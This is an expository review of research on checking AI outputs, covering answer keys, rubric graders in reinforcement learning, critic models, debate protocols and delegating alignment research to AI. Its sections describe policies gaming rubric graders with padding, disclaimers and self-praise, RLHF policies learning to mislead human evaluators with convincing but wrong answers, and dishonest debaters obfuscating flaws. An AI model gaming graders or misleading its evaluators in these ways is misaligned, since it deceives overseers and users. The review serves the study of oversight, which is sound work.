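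Tests for computer programs had a similar problem. Models that were good at judging whether a program was correct wrote sets of tests that only 19 to 42 per cent of correct programs passed, often because the tests checked for requirements that were not in the task.

Omissions are also hard to catch, because a reviewer has to think of the missing entry rather than question one already in the key. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in keys, models found the wrong entries six to seven times as often as the omissions.

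The researchers then trained policies against model-written answer keys. On a word-list task where the key contained 93 per cent of the acceptable answers, accuracy was 1.9 points lower than with a complete key. On a synonym task it was 18.5 points lower. The true gap on that task may be smaller, because the researchers measured accuracy against WordNet, a lexical database that lacks some synonyms. Both gaps appeared in all six pairs of training runs.

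The remedy depends on whether a simple rule defines the correct answers. If one does, a developer can have the model write the rule as a program or reason before listing the answers. Reasoning cut GPT-5.1's gap between judging and listing from 0.26 to 0.01, but it did not reliably fix program tests. For those, Chen and colleagues discarded any set of tests that rejected a program known to be correct. Except with the weakest models, this cut wrongful rejections from 58–92 per cent to 5 per cent or less. However, only 5 to 39 per cent of the sets remained. Replacing wrong expected outputs with a correct program's outputs produced 3 to 11 times as many usable sets. Both methods need at least one solution that is already trusted.

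A judge of factual answers can also consult evidence outside the answer key. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) estimate in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* that about 30 per cent of the answers marked wrong in EVOUNA, a collection of graded answers, are factually correct. LLM judges that see only the reference answers tend to repeat these mistakes. The researchers' grader, FactForm, accepts an answer that matches a reference and otherwise consults a short note based on Wikipedia. FactForm prepares the note from the question alone, so a policy's answer can't influence the evidence.

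Compared with a judge that returned yes or no from the references alone, FactForm reduced the average score lost by correct answers from 0.20 to 0.08, but raised the average score given to wrong answers from 0.03 to 0.07. That trade-off is good for measuring accuracy but may be worse for training, because a policy can learn to produce the kinds of wrong answer that a judge accepts. In code-generation experiments in Gupta and Joshi's review, wrongly accepting answers did more harm than wrongly rejecting them at the same total error rate, even when the errors were random.

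## Rubric graders in training

Medical advice or an explanation of a research field rarely has one correct answer that a key could list. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of things a good answer should do, and have a language model check each item. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such checks as a training reward. One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient, whose blood has become dangerously acidic, in the first four hours. Three of its seven rubric items, slightly shortened, are:

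- The answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours (weight 5).
- It explains that doctors correct only part of the imbalance at first, to avoid complications (weight 4).
- It does not mention the risks of correcting too fast (weight −1).

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as

reward = (weights of positive items met + sizes of negative weights avoided) / total size of all weights

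With these three items, an answer that gives only the dose earns 5/10, or 0.5. Adding the explanation and the risks raises the reward to 1. Even the negative item penalises an omission, so the policy can gain by adding text. An answer that gives the dose, the explanation and the risks but also makes a false claim about another drug still scores 1. If the only item were "the answer matches the known one", the formula would give the pass-or-fail reward of RLVR.

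Gunjal and colleagues found that training with rubric rewards raised HealthBench scores by up to 31 per cent compared with training on a plain rating from 1 to 10. HealthBench is a set of health conversations with rubrics written by doctors. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the test answers, so some of the gain may come from fitting answers to that grader. This is less of a concern for the gain of up to 7 per cent on multiple-choice science questions.

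### A weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with a weak grader and once with a strong one in each field. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then regraded the answers with the same rubrics. The panel had no influence on training.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the items that the training grader had begun to credit since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these items, by weight, that all three panel members reject. Suppose the grader newly credits items with weights 5, 3 and 2. The whole panel rejects the second item, and one member rejects the third. Only the second item counts, so the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30 per cent.

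| Training grader | Agreement with panel before training, medicine / science (%) | Exploitation rate, medicine (%) | Exploitation rate, science (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9 / 75.8 | rose from 39 to 65 | rose from 63 to 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1 / 92.1 | 15–21, no upward trend | 19–28, no upward trend |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with the weak grader, showed a similar rise of about 25 points.

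The level of these rates is hard to interpret. Borderline items can switch between credited and uncredited by chance, and graders probably make most of their mistakes on them. Newly credited items would therefore include many errors even if the policy exploited nothing. The panel's own score provides stronger evidence, because it stopped rising. In the medical run with the weak grader, it rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450, while the training grader's score kept climbing. In the same run, HealthBench scores, which a different model graded, rose from 21.4 to 29.3 per cent by step 200 and then fell to 27.7. With the strong grader, they reached 31.9 per cent and stayed close to that. By these measures, training with the weak grader improved the policy, but further training lost some of the improvement.

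The panel is also an imperfect standard. On a separate set of answers, the researchers compared each model's verdicts with those of medical experts, using a measure that counts passes and fails equally. The panel members scored about 80 out of 100, the strong grader 80.2 and the weak grader 76.3. The weak grader was therefore only modestly worse at grading answers from other models, which was little indication of what would happen when a policy trained against it.

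*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same divergence in Qwen3 models. On difficult HealthBench questions, the training grader's score rose to 72 per cent, while a stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and then fell. Nearly all of the training grader's mistakes favoured the policy. The share of cases in which it rejected an item that the stronger grader accepted never exceeded 3.1 per cent.

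### How the graders failed

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a training grader credited an item that the whole panel rejected. They had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each case, then had a smaller model sort the descriptions. The last column of the table gives invented examples for the bicarbonate question.

| Failure | Share of cases (%) | An answer that might pass |
|---|---|---|
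| Crediting an item that the answer only partly meets | 36.0 | Recommends a partial correction but gives no reason |
| Treating something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6 | Advises frequent blood tests, from which the grader infers a warning about correcting too fast |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4 | Recommends "a cautious dose" instead of about 150 milliequivalents |

All three mistakes let the policy get credit for an item without doing its hardest part. It can mention a partial correction without giving the reason for it, or recommend caution without stating the dose. A few general sentences can touch on several items, and each extra sentence gives the grader another chance to find a match. Graders made these mistakes even though the grading prompt told them to credit an item only if the answer met every part of it. The weak grader made about seven times as many as the strong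 one, but the mix of the three types was almost the same.

A policy also has to come across a grader's weakness before training can reinforce exploiting it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by adding a bonus to a grader's score whenever an answer contained certain words, a particular layout, good wishes or self-praise. The policy learned to collect the bonus in six of eight runs. In both datasets, it started sooner with features that already tended to accompany good answers. On health questions, it began exploiting good wishes at about step 68 and self-praise at about step 460. The researchers suggest that in the other two runs the feature was too rare for the policy to discover in time.

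Once discovered, the layout spread more slowly than the other features. When asked directly for each feature, the untrained policy produced the layout 66 per cent of the time and the words every time. Half-met rubric items should be easy both to discover and to produce, because ordinary answers contain many of them.

### What the rubric left out

A grader can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this in the medical policy trained with the strong grader. The panel of judges compared the policy's answers with the original model's on 500 questions. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when they did not. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

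| | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9 per cent was on criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content. Training raised the share of reward criteria that the policy satisfied from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of penalty criteria it satisfied fell slightly. The largest increase, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent, was in safety disclaimers such as advice to consult a doctor, which a policy can add to almost any answer.

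The answers also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more false claims. Among answers to the same question, those that satisfied more inclusion items tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of false claims, so the policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. These are correlations, and the researchers did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would prevent the decline.

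The prompt for the judges without the rubric listed the qualities in the table and told them to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several errors. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from differences between two written descriptions of quality. No doctors or patients compared the answers. A reader who wants every possibility covered might accept the extra length, but probably not the extra false claims.

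The overall rating fell less with the strong grader than with the weak one. In medicine it fell by 0.95 points versus 2.26, and in science by 0.31 versus 1.65.

An obvious remedy is to add more items about what to avoid. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing such items from their rubrics made no difference to HealthBench scores. But about three quarters of the weight in HealthBench's own rubrics rewards what a response includes, so its scores could easily fail to reflect the benefit. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for repairing defective rubrics before training.

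### A check that needs no outside grader

Regrading every item with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper check, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how likely the policy would be to write each token of those answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. The gap is the average, over all tokens, of

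ln(probability without the rubric) − ln(probability with the rubric)

If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is ln(0.4/0.5), or −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap shrinks to −0.11. A gap closer to zero means the policy has learned to write more as it would with the rubric, even when it sees only the question.

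In all four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak grader, the gap stopped closing partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training grader's score peaked only at or near the end, so it was not useful for deciding when to stop.

The check works because the policy can already follow a rubric when it sees one. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model's answers 0.75 when the rubric was in its prompt and 0.25 when it wasn't. But the gap can't be used to find what the rubric leaves out, because it is measured against answers that follow the same rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept closing even though judges without the rubric rated the trained policy's answers worse than the original model's.

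### A model that judges its own stories

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, improved a model's fiction by using its own judgements as the reward. They define the generation-verification gap as

average quality of the answer a model picks from N of its own − average quality of a single answer

A positive gap means that the model can select better answers than it typically writes. To test for one, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B each picked the best of N of their own stories, and GPT-5.2 judged the quality. The chosen stories beat single, unselected stories more than half the time even with N = 2. The advantage grew with N and was larger for Qwen3-8B.

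The judge during training is a frozen copy of the starting model. The policy writes eight stories for each prompt, and the judge compares every pair on one criterion at a time, such as whether the plot is coherent. A story's reward for that criterion is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, up to 13. The newest counts for half of the reward, and the older ones share the other half equally. With three criteria, a story that wins six of its seven comparisons on the newest criterion, three on one older criterion and four on the other gets a reward of 0.5 × 6/7 + 0.25 × 3/7 + 0.25 × 4/7, or 0.68.

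Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, one by the trained 4-billion-parameter policy and one by the original model, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained policy's story 70.5 per cent of the time and showed no significant preference for longer stories. Their agreement was moderate (kappa 0.55). On a separate benchmark, three frontier models picked the trained policy in 59.2 to 69.3 per cent of comparisons.

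The researchers also tested the two parts of the method separately. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred each policy to the original model on a third set of prompts, FictionBench.

| Reward | All criteria at once (%) | One criterion added at a time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score for each story | 57.5 | 55.7 |
| Comparisons between stories | 69.6 | 73.9 |

Most of the gain in fiction came from comparing stories. The extra benefit of adding criteria gradually is less certain, because three random orders of the criteria gave win rates from 73.9 to 81.0 per cent. Adding a KL penalty to the full method reduced its win rate to 50.5 per cent.

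Another experiment partly supports changing the criteria. The researchers trained policies on one criterion each for 200 steps. Each policy's stories kept improving on its criterion, but their overall quality peaked near step 100 and then declined. This is another case of overoptimisation, and it is why the method changes criteria after 100 steps.

### What would reconcile the results

The strength of the judge can't explain the difference. A judge with 4 billion parameters helped a policy write better stories, while one with about 120 billion helped produce medical answers that other judges rated worse than the original model's. A formula from Motwani and colleagues points to a better explanation. For a choice between two answers, they show that

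gap = average difference in quality × (chance of picking the better answer − 1/2)

where pairs with larger differences count for more in the second factor. If two answers differ by 0.2 on average and the judge picks the better one 65 per cent of the time, the gap is 0.2 × 0.15, or 0.03. If the judge picks the better one only 40 per cent of the time, the gap is −0.02, and training on its choices makes the policy worse. The researchers prove that a sufficiently small training step changes average quality in proportion to the gap at that moment. A positive gap before training therefore doesn't guarantee that step 500 will help.

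This would explain the medical result. Once the policy's longer answers satisfy more of the rubric but are worse overall, a grader that follows the rubric faithfully will tend to pick the worse answer. The fiction criteria were harder to satisfy by adding text because most of them concerned the story as a whole, and a policy can't make a plot coherent by adding a sentence. Stories were also limited to 1,024 tokens, compared with 2,000 for the medical answers. And readers can see most of what makes a story good, whereas a false medical claim can look just like a true one.

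Changing the criteria probably explains only part of the difference. Yang and colleagues hid a random half of each rubric's items at every training step. In science, the stronger grader's score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 when the training grader always used the full rubric. When Motwani and colleagues tried a similar method on fiction, it raised the win rate on FictionBench from 57.5 to 65.7 per cent but lowered it on another benchmark from 61.1 to 55.4.

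Motwani and colleagues also applied their full method to health questions, where it raised the HealthBench score by 14.6 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for a fixed rubric. The first three of their 13 health criteria were factual correctness, avoiding harmful advice and not inventing clinical details, all of which Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics mostly neglected. But a higher HealthBench score doesn't show that the answers were better overall. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong grader, the score rose by almost half, yet judges without the rubric rated the answers to the same questions slightly worse than the original model's, at 4.41 compared with 4.64. A more direct test would have doctors compare answers to health questions from Motwani and colleagues' trained and original models, without a rubric and with time to check the claims.

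## Critics that point out flaws for human judges

People who rate AI answers seldom have time to check every claim. Like reward models, they rely on cues, such as a confident argument or a program that works on one simple example. One remedy is to give the rater a critic, a model that points out specific flaws. The rater then only has to confirm a flaw, which usually takes less work than finding it.

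### Wrong answers that pass a quick check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. In one task, a policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a policy wrote Python programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. They could write tests and run the code. The evaluators, 35 readers for the first task and 10 programming students for the second, did not know whether an answer came from the policy before or after training.

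The researchers used substitutes for the evaluators' verdicts as the reward. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they imitated human checking. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests in the collection.

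| | Questions, task-specific reward model | Questions, Arena reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Mistaken verdicts before training (%) | 42.9 | 40.8 | 31.3 |
| Mistaken verdicts after training (%) | 58.5 | 48.2 | 45.7 |
| Wrong answers accepted before training (%) | 41.0 | 46.7 | 29.6 |
| Wrong answers accepted after training (%) | 65.1 | 70.2 | 47.9 |

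Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. Lack of effort doesn't explain the result, because evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator tried, but after training, some passed every test the evaluators wrote. These programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on testing. In the reading task, the trained policy invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the policy became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

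Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the reading experiment's code. The reward models never saw the passage. The policy saw only its beginning, and by GPT-4o's estimate that was too little to answer 86 to 88 per cent of the questions. Neither the reward models nor the policy usually had enough information to identify the right answer, so the policy could raise its reward only by arguing better.

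Chandna and colleagues re-ran the version with the Arena reward model, using a newer language model and giving both networks the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming policy. The programming setup also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

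The original study therefore shows that a policy can become more persuasive when its reward contains little information about correctness. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, because a policy with access to the passage could get more reward by answering correctly.

### Giving the judge something to confirm

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) tested critic models on summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom. The critic pointed out that the story was set in a video game, which a reader could confirm from the words "Minecraft Steve" at the end of the passage.

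People listed all the flaws they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, with those it rated most helpful at the top. People who saw critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws in roughly the same time. They found flaws in 78 per cent of the model's summaries, compared with 54 per cent for people working alone.

A longer list of flaws isn't necessarily better, since people might accept false criticisms. The researchers therefore had writers produce misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-detect flaw, and record that flaw. The same writers then judged the flaws that other people reported.

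| | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| People who found the planted flaw (%) | 27 | 45 |
| Valid flaws found per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Reported flaws that the writer judged valid (%) | 73 | 71 |

The critic helped people find more real flaws without noticeably increasing the share of false ones. But most people still missed the planted flaw, and most of the extra flaws found across the whole experiment were minor. The task was also fairly easy for people to judge without help, and the researchers did not train a policy on the assisted judgements.

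### Generating, discriminating and critiquing

A critic can only help with flaws it can put into words. To measure this limit, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities on the same scale:

- **Generation (G)** is the average quality of a single answer.
- **Discrimination (D)** is the average quality after best-of-N selection, when the model keeps the answer it considers least likely to contain a flaw.
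- **Critique (C)** is the average quality when the model instead writes a critique of each answer, a person judges how valid and severe each critique is, and the answer with the least serious confirmed flaw wins.

The main experiments used two answers per question (N = 2). Suppose a model answers correctly 40 per cent of the time. Two independent answers are then both right in 16 per cent of cases, and exactly one is right in 48 per cent. If discrimination picks the right answer in 80 per cent of these mixed pairs, D is 16 + 0.8 × 48, or 54.4 per cent. If critiques lead to the right answer in 70 per cent of them, C is 49.6 per cent. Discrimination then beats generation by 14.4 points, critique beats it by 9.6, and discrimination beats critique by 4.8.

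One network learned all three tasks, so any information the policy has about a mistake should also be available to the critic. A gap between the scores then reflects how hard each task is and how well the model can use its knowledge. If a separate network had written the critiques, a high C might have shown only that the critic had more knowledge than the policy.

Both discrimination and critique beat generation, except when a model could not do the task at all. Discrimination beat critique on summaries and a logic puzzle, but critique beat discrimination on addition and a set of reading questions. Critique probably did better on those two tasks because its measure includes a check on the critique. Suppose a model has written 505,579 + 900,050 = 1,505,629 and suspects, without much confidence, that the hundred-thousands digit should be 4. As a critic, it can offer that guess, and the checking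 program will confirm it. If the guess were wrong, the program would reject it and the answer would not be penalised. As a discriminator, the model has to score the answer using its own uncertain judgement.

On summaries, larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers, but models of every size were better at telling good answers from bad ones than at critiquing them, by about the same margin. Showing people eight critiques instead of one narrowed this gap but did not close it. Saunders and colleagues take this to mean that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not express as critiques. If so, a person relying on the critic would miss some flaws that the same network can detect, and training on that person's ratings would favour answers with those flaws.

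The discriminator's lead could also come from a shortcut. Saunders and colleagues note that a discriminator might recognise the writing style of a careless labeller and lower the score without identifying any flaw, so it would have none to explain. One could test for this by rewriting all the answers in the same style before scoring them. If the lead disappeared, the discriminator had probably been using style.

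### Checking proofs at the level of an olympiad

Far more capable models have since checked work that even experts find hard to check. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), Pandit, Xu and colleagues collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems, most of which required proofs. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in these solutions and judged 58 per cent of them correct.

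Each model then checked its own solutions. On all but a few problems, it marked a higher share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. The researchers conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving. However, a checker that accepts every step scores the same as the solve rate. If six of a solution's ten steps are right, it scores 60 per cent without detecting any mistakes. To beat the solve rate, a checker only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones. The marking rules make this easier because any step that depends on an earlier mistake also counts as wrong. A checker that finds the first mistake can often reject the later steps for the same reason.

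Balanced accuracy is a better test, because a checker that never reports a mistake scores only 50 per cent in both columns below.

| Checker | Marking each step (%) | Locating the first mistake (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5 | 70.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2 | 52.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.3 | 49.4 |

The weaker checkers accepted nearly everything. Even a fairly strong open model accepted a general claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro had proved for only one value. A human judge needs a critic to locate the first mistake, which was harder than marking steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on that task rose from 52.5 to 66.1 per cent when it was asked to mark every step and the first one it rejected was taken as its answer.

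More reasoning before the verdict also helped, but a majority vote among up to 16 quick verdicts from the same model made almost no difference. Pandit and colleagues suggest that many quick readings can't replace a careful one because a proof has to be followed in order.

### When help becomes another shortcut

A critic's verdict can become a cue that people accept without checking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), using 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged 87.7 per cent of the sentences correctly, while majority votes of people working without AI help were right 80.6 per cent of the time.

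People were still more accurate than the AI on the 280 sentences about which it was least confident, at 71.3 per cent compared with 60.5 per cent. Using people's verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent, or 91.3 per cent when people also saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or conclusion. This evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Showing people the AI's explanation, confidence and verdict led them to rely too much on the AI.

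As people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues also cite an earlier result on CriticGPT, OpenAI's critic for computer code. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) likewise concludes that it is hard to help people judge an AI that is usually right. In one of its two studies, people checked GPT-4's long answers by researching them online, and one group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims.

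Critics can also make judges less independent of one another. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Because the trial covered only one paper, it can't show whether the critique corrected extreme opinions or anchored everyone to the same view.

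### Flaws that nobody can locate

All these methods assume that the critic can find something specific to show. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, which extends the idea to arguments too long for a person to read. One AI system breaks its argument into smaller claims, and an opponent picks one to challenge. They repeat this until they disagree about something a person can judge, such as which version of a software library is in use.

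*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a way to defeat this process, found in experiments with human debaters on physics questions. A dishonest debater can build a long argument in which a few steps are false but neither side knows which ones. The debater picks a supporting claim that sounds reasonable and would have about an even chance of being true if the conclusion were false, then defends that claim in the same way, and so on. Eventually the argument rests on many plausible claims, some of them false, that together make the conclusion easy to defend.

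Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. A dishonest debater who says that it has no prime factors can split the argument into two claims, that there are none below some number X and that there are none above it. An honest opponent can run a fast test showing that factors exist, but would have to learn where they are to say which claim is false. With a number as small as 391, the opponent could point to 17 as a factor.

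They doubt that this argument would fool a judge, because the honest side has a much shorter proof. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss, because the honest ones were also long and a single mistake could ruin them too. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. A judge who checks 20 at random has a 2 per cent chance of finding it. Otherwise, every step the judge checks is correct, just as in an honest argument. The honest opponent can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument.

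### Betting on where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes a form of debate in which the critic doesn't have to locate the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) published the first version, and three further authors later found and corrected an error in its main theorem. In the revised version of July 2026, one system, the prover, answers a question and divides its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers too high or too low and defends that subclaim in the next round. The prover gains reward if it is right about the direction of the error and loses reward if it is wrong. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimator's probability.

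Suppose an argument needs ten subclaims to be true, and exactly one is false, but neither system can tell which. In the older form of debate, an opponent choosing at random misses the false one nine times out of ten. In the new form, the estimator can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90 per cent chance of being true. If the prover picks one and bets that 90 per cent is too low, its average gain is

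0.9 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = 0.09 − 0.09 = 0

The dishonest prover gains nothing from hiding the flaw. If all ten subclaims are true and the estimator still gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true, an honest prover gains 0.1 whichever one it picks. Possible rewards grow from round to round, so a gain when the estimator is finally caught in an error outweighs any earlier losses.

An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. If two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be overturned to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. In a chain of ten steps that must all be right, ρ is 10, because a 10 per cent chance of error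 in each step can make an error somewhere in the chain certain.

An honest prover with a stable argument can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of subclaims. With three levels, that is 1/256 for the drug studies and 1/10,000 for the chain. The smaller this reward, the more debates a developer has to run before training can favour honesty. A prover with no stable argument may lose even when it is right. The protocol rejects both fragile honest arguments and obfuscated dishonest ones, so it doesn't solve Barnes and Christiano's problem of telling them apart. Rejecting both protects people from being misled but makes the method less useful.

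The guarantee for honest provers also assumes that the prover can correctly answer every subclaim in its own argument. The protection against dishonest provers requires the estimator to have enough computing power. The theorem's bound on that power includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round, so going from two subclaims to ten multiplies that factor by about 17 million. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but it constructs one from the true answers, and training would have to find one without them. The result also concerns average rewards, so the judge can still be wrong about an individual question.

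Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical claims, where one bad step can ruin a proof, and debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. In code review, for example, an estimator could give low probabilities to parts of a program that look likely to contain bugs, and the programmer would have to supply enough tests to show that the program works. The proposal is still theoretical and relies on people judging the final claims correctly. If people reliably misjudge some kind of claim, a prover could steer the debate towards it.

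## Handing alignment research to AI and checking the results

Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend. In December 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed leaving most of this research to AI. His essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* argues that people only need to build an automated alignment researcher that makes progress faster than they can, and then judge its work, which Leike considers much easier than doing it. In 2023 OpenAI formed a team to build a roughly human-level automated researcher and use it to align far more capable AI within four years. Leike discusses the plan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview on the podcast AXRP.

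The automated researcher wouldn't have to be fully trustworthy. Leike writes that it could work without internet access or a lasting memory, and that people should discard any result they can't rigorously evaluate. Safety then depends on the evaluation, and the argument needs four premises:

1. Checking alignment research is easier than producing it.
2. Checking stays easier when developers train or select the system to pass the check.
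3. The check covers what matters for safety.
4. People catch the remaining errors before they do lasting harm.

### Reviewing a paper and writing one

Leike supports the first premise with everyday cases. Spectators who could never play professional football can see who is winning, and companies can judge employees in far less time than the work takes. For research, he estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. In an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, separate committees still agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 per cent of the time.

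That agreement is less impressive once corrected for chance. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, two committees choosing at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time, so 77 per cent is only about 39 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement. At 77 per cent agreement, each committee would reject 46 per cent of the papers the other accepted. Two committees can also agree because they respond to the same superficial cue. Leike grants that the figures concern what gets into NeurIPS, which may not be what advances knowledge.

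He also lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether some data is an encrypted picture of a dog.

### A program that halts

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues that people believe checking is generally easier than producing because they look only at problems that are easy to check. His counterexample is programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop. Writing one is trivial, since it can print a word and end, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts. He draws the much weaker conclusion that checking is easier than producing for problems in NP, the class defined by easy checking.

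One reply is that an overseer only needs to judge the program it is given, so it doesn't need a method that works for every program. Paul Christiano adds that the overseer can reject programs that are hard to judge. For example, someone might ask for a program that halts and receive one that searches every proof in ordinary arithmetic and halts if it finds a contradiction. The overseer can't tell whether this program will halt, but it can reject the program and ask for another.

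The overseer can also ask for a proof. It is easy to prove that a program counting down from ten will stop, because the count falls by one at each step until it reaches zero. Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on alignment theory, points out that for a fixed yes-or-no problem, checking a proof never has to be harder than finding one. In the worst case, the checker can ignore the proof and run the producer's own method. But a person overseeing a more capable AI system may not have that method or be able to follow it.

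Wentworth answers, in a discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, that most practical questions are too vague for a proof to settle. If an AI system gave him a mathematical proof that a certain fridge best served his long-term values, he couldn't check it, because he doesn't understand those values well enough to tell whether the proof describes them correctly. Likewise, if a contractor sends him a large program, stating formally what it should do could take as much work as writing it. Having a machine check the proof doesn't solve this problem when nobody can confirm that the formal statement is the intended one.

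### Buyers who cannot judge what they buy

Wentworth's post also uses household products to argue that checking isn't easy. He expects that researching almost any item in his house, such as his keyboard, desk or fridge, would reveal a flaw that makes his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. Because buyers don't know what to look for, manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws. One of his examples is the single-hose portable air conditioner, which he and Christiano have debated at length. It blows indoor air outside, so warm air leaks in to replace it, but a buyer in front of it feels only the cold air.

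He expects the same of alignment research done by AI. People would get work with flaws they hadn't thought to look for, because they don't fully understand what they want. He thinks Christiano's view of checking is almost certainly wrong, but he still thinks delegation has a real chance of succeeding.

Leike uses consumer products to argue the opposite. People can compare smartphones with the help of reviews, even if they couldn't build one. But he makes an exception for nutritional supplements, which often lack the benefits or ingredients they claim, because testing them takes laboratory equipment. The two agree that markets fail when buyers can't check quality, but disagree about how often that happens.

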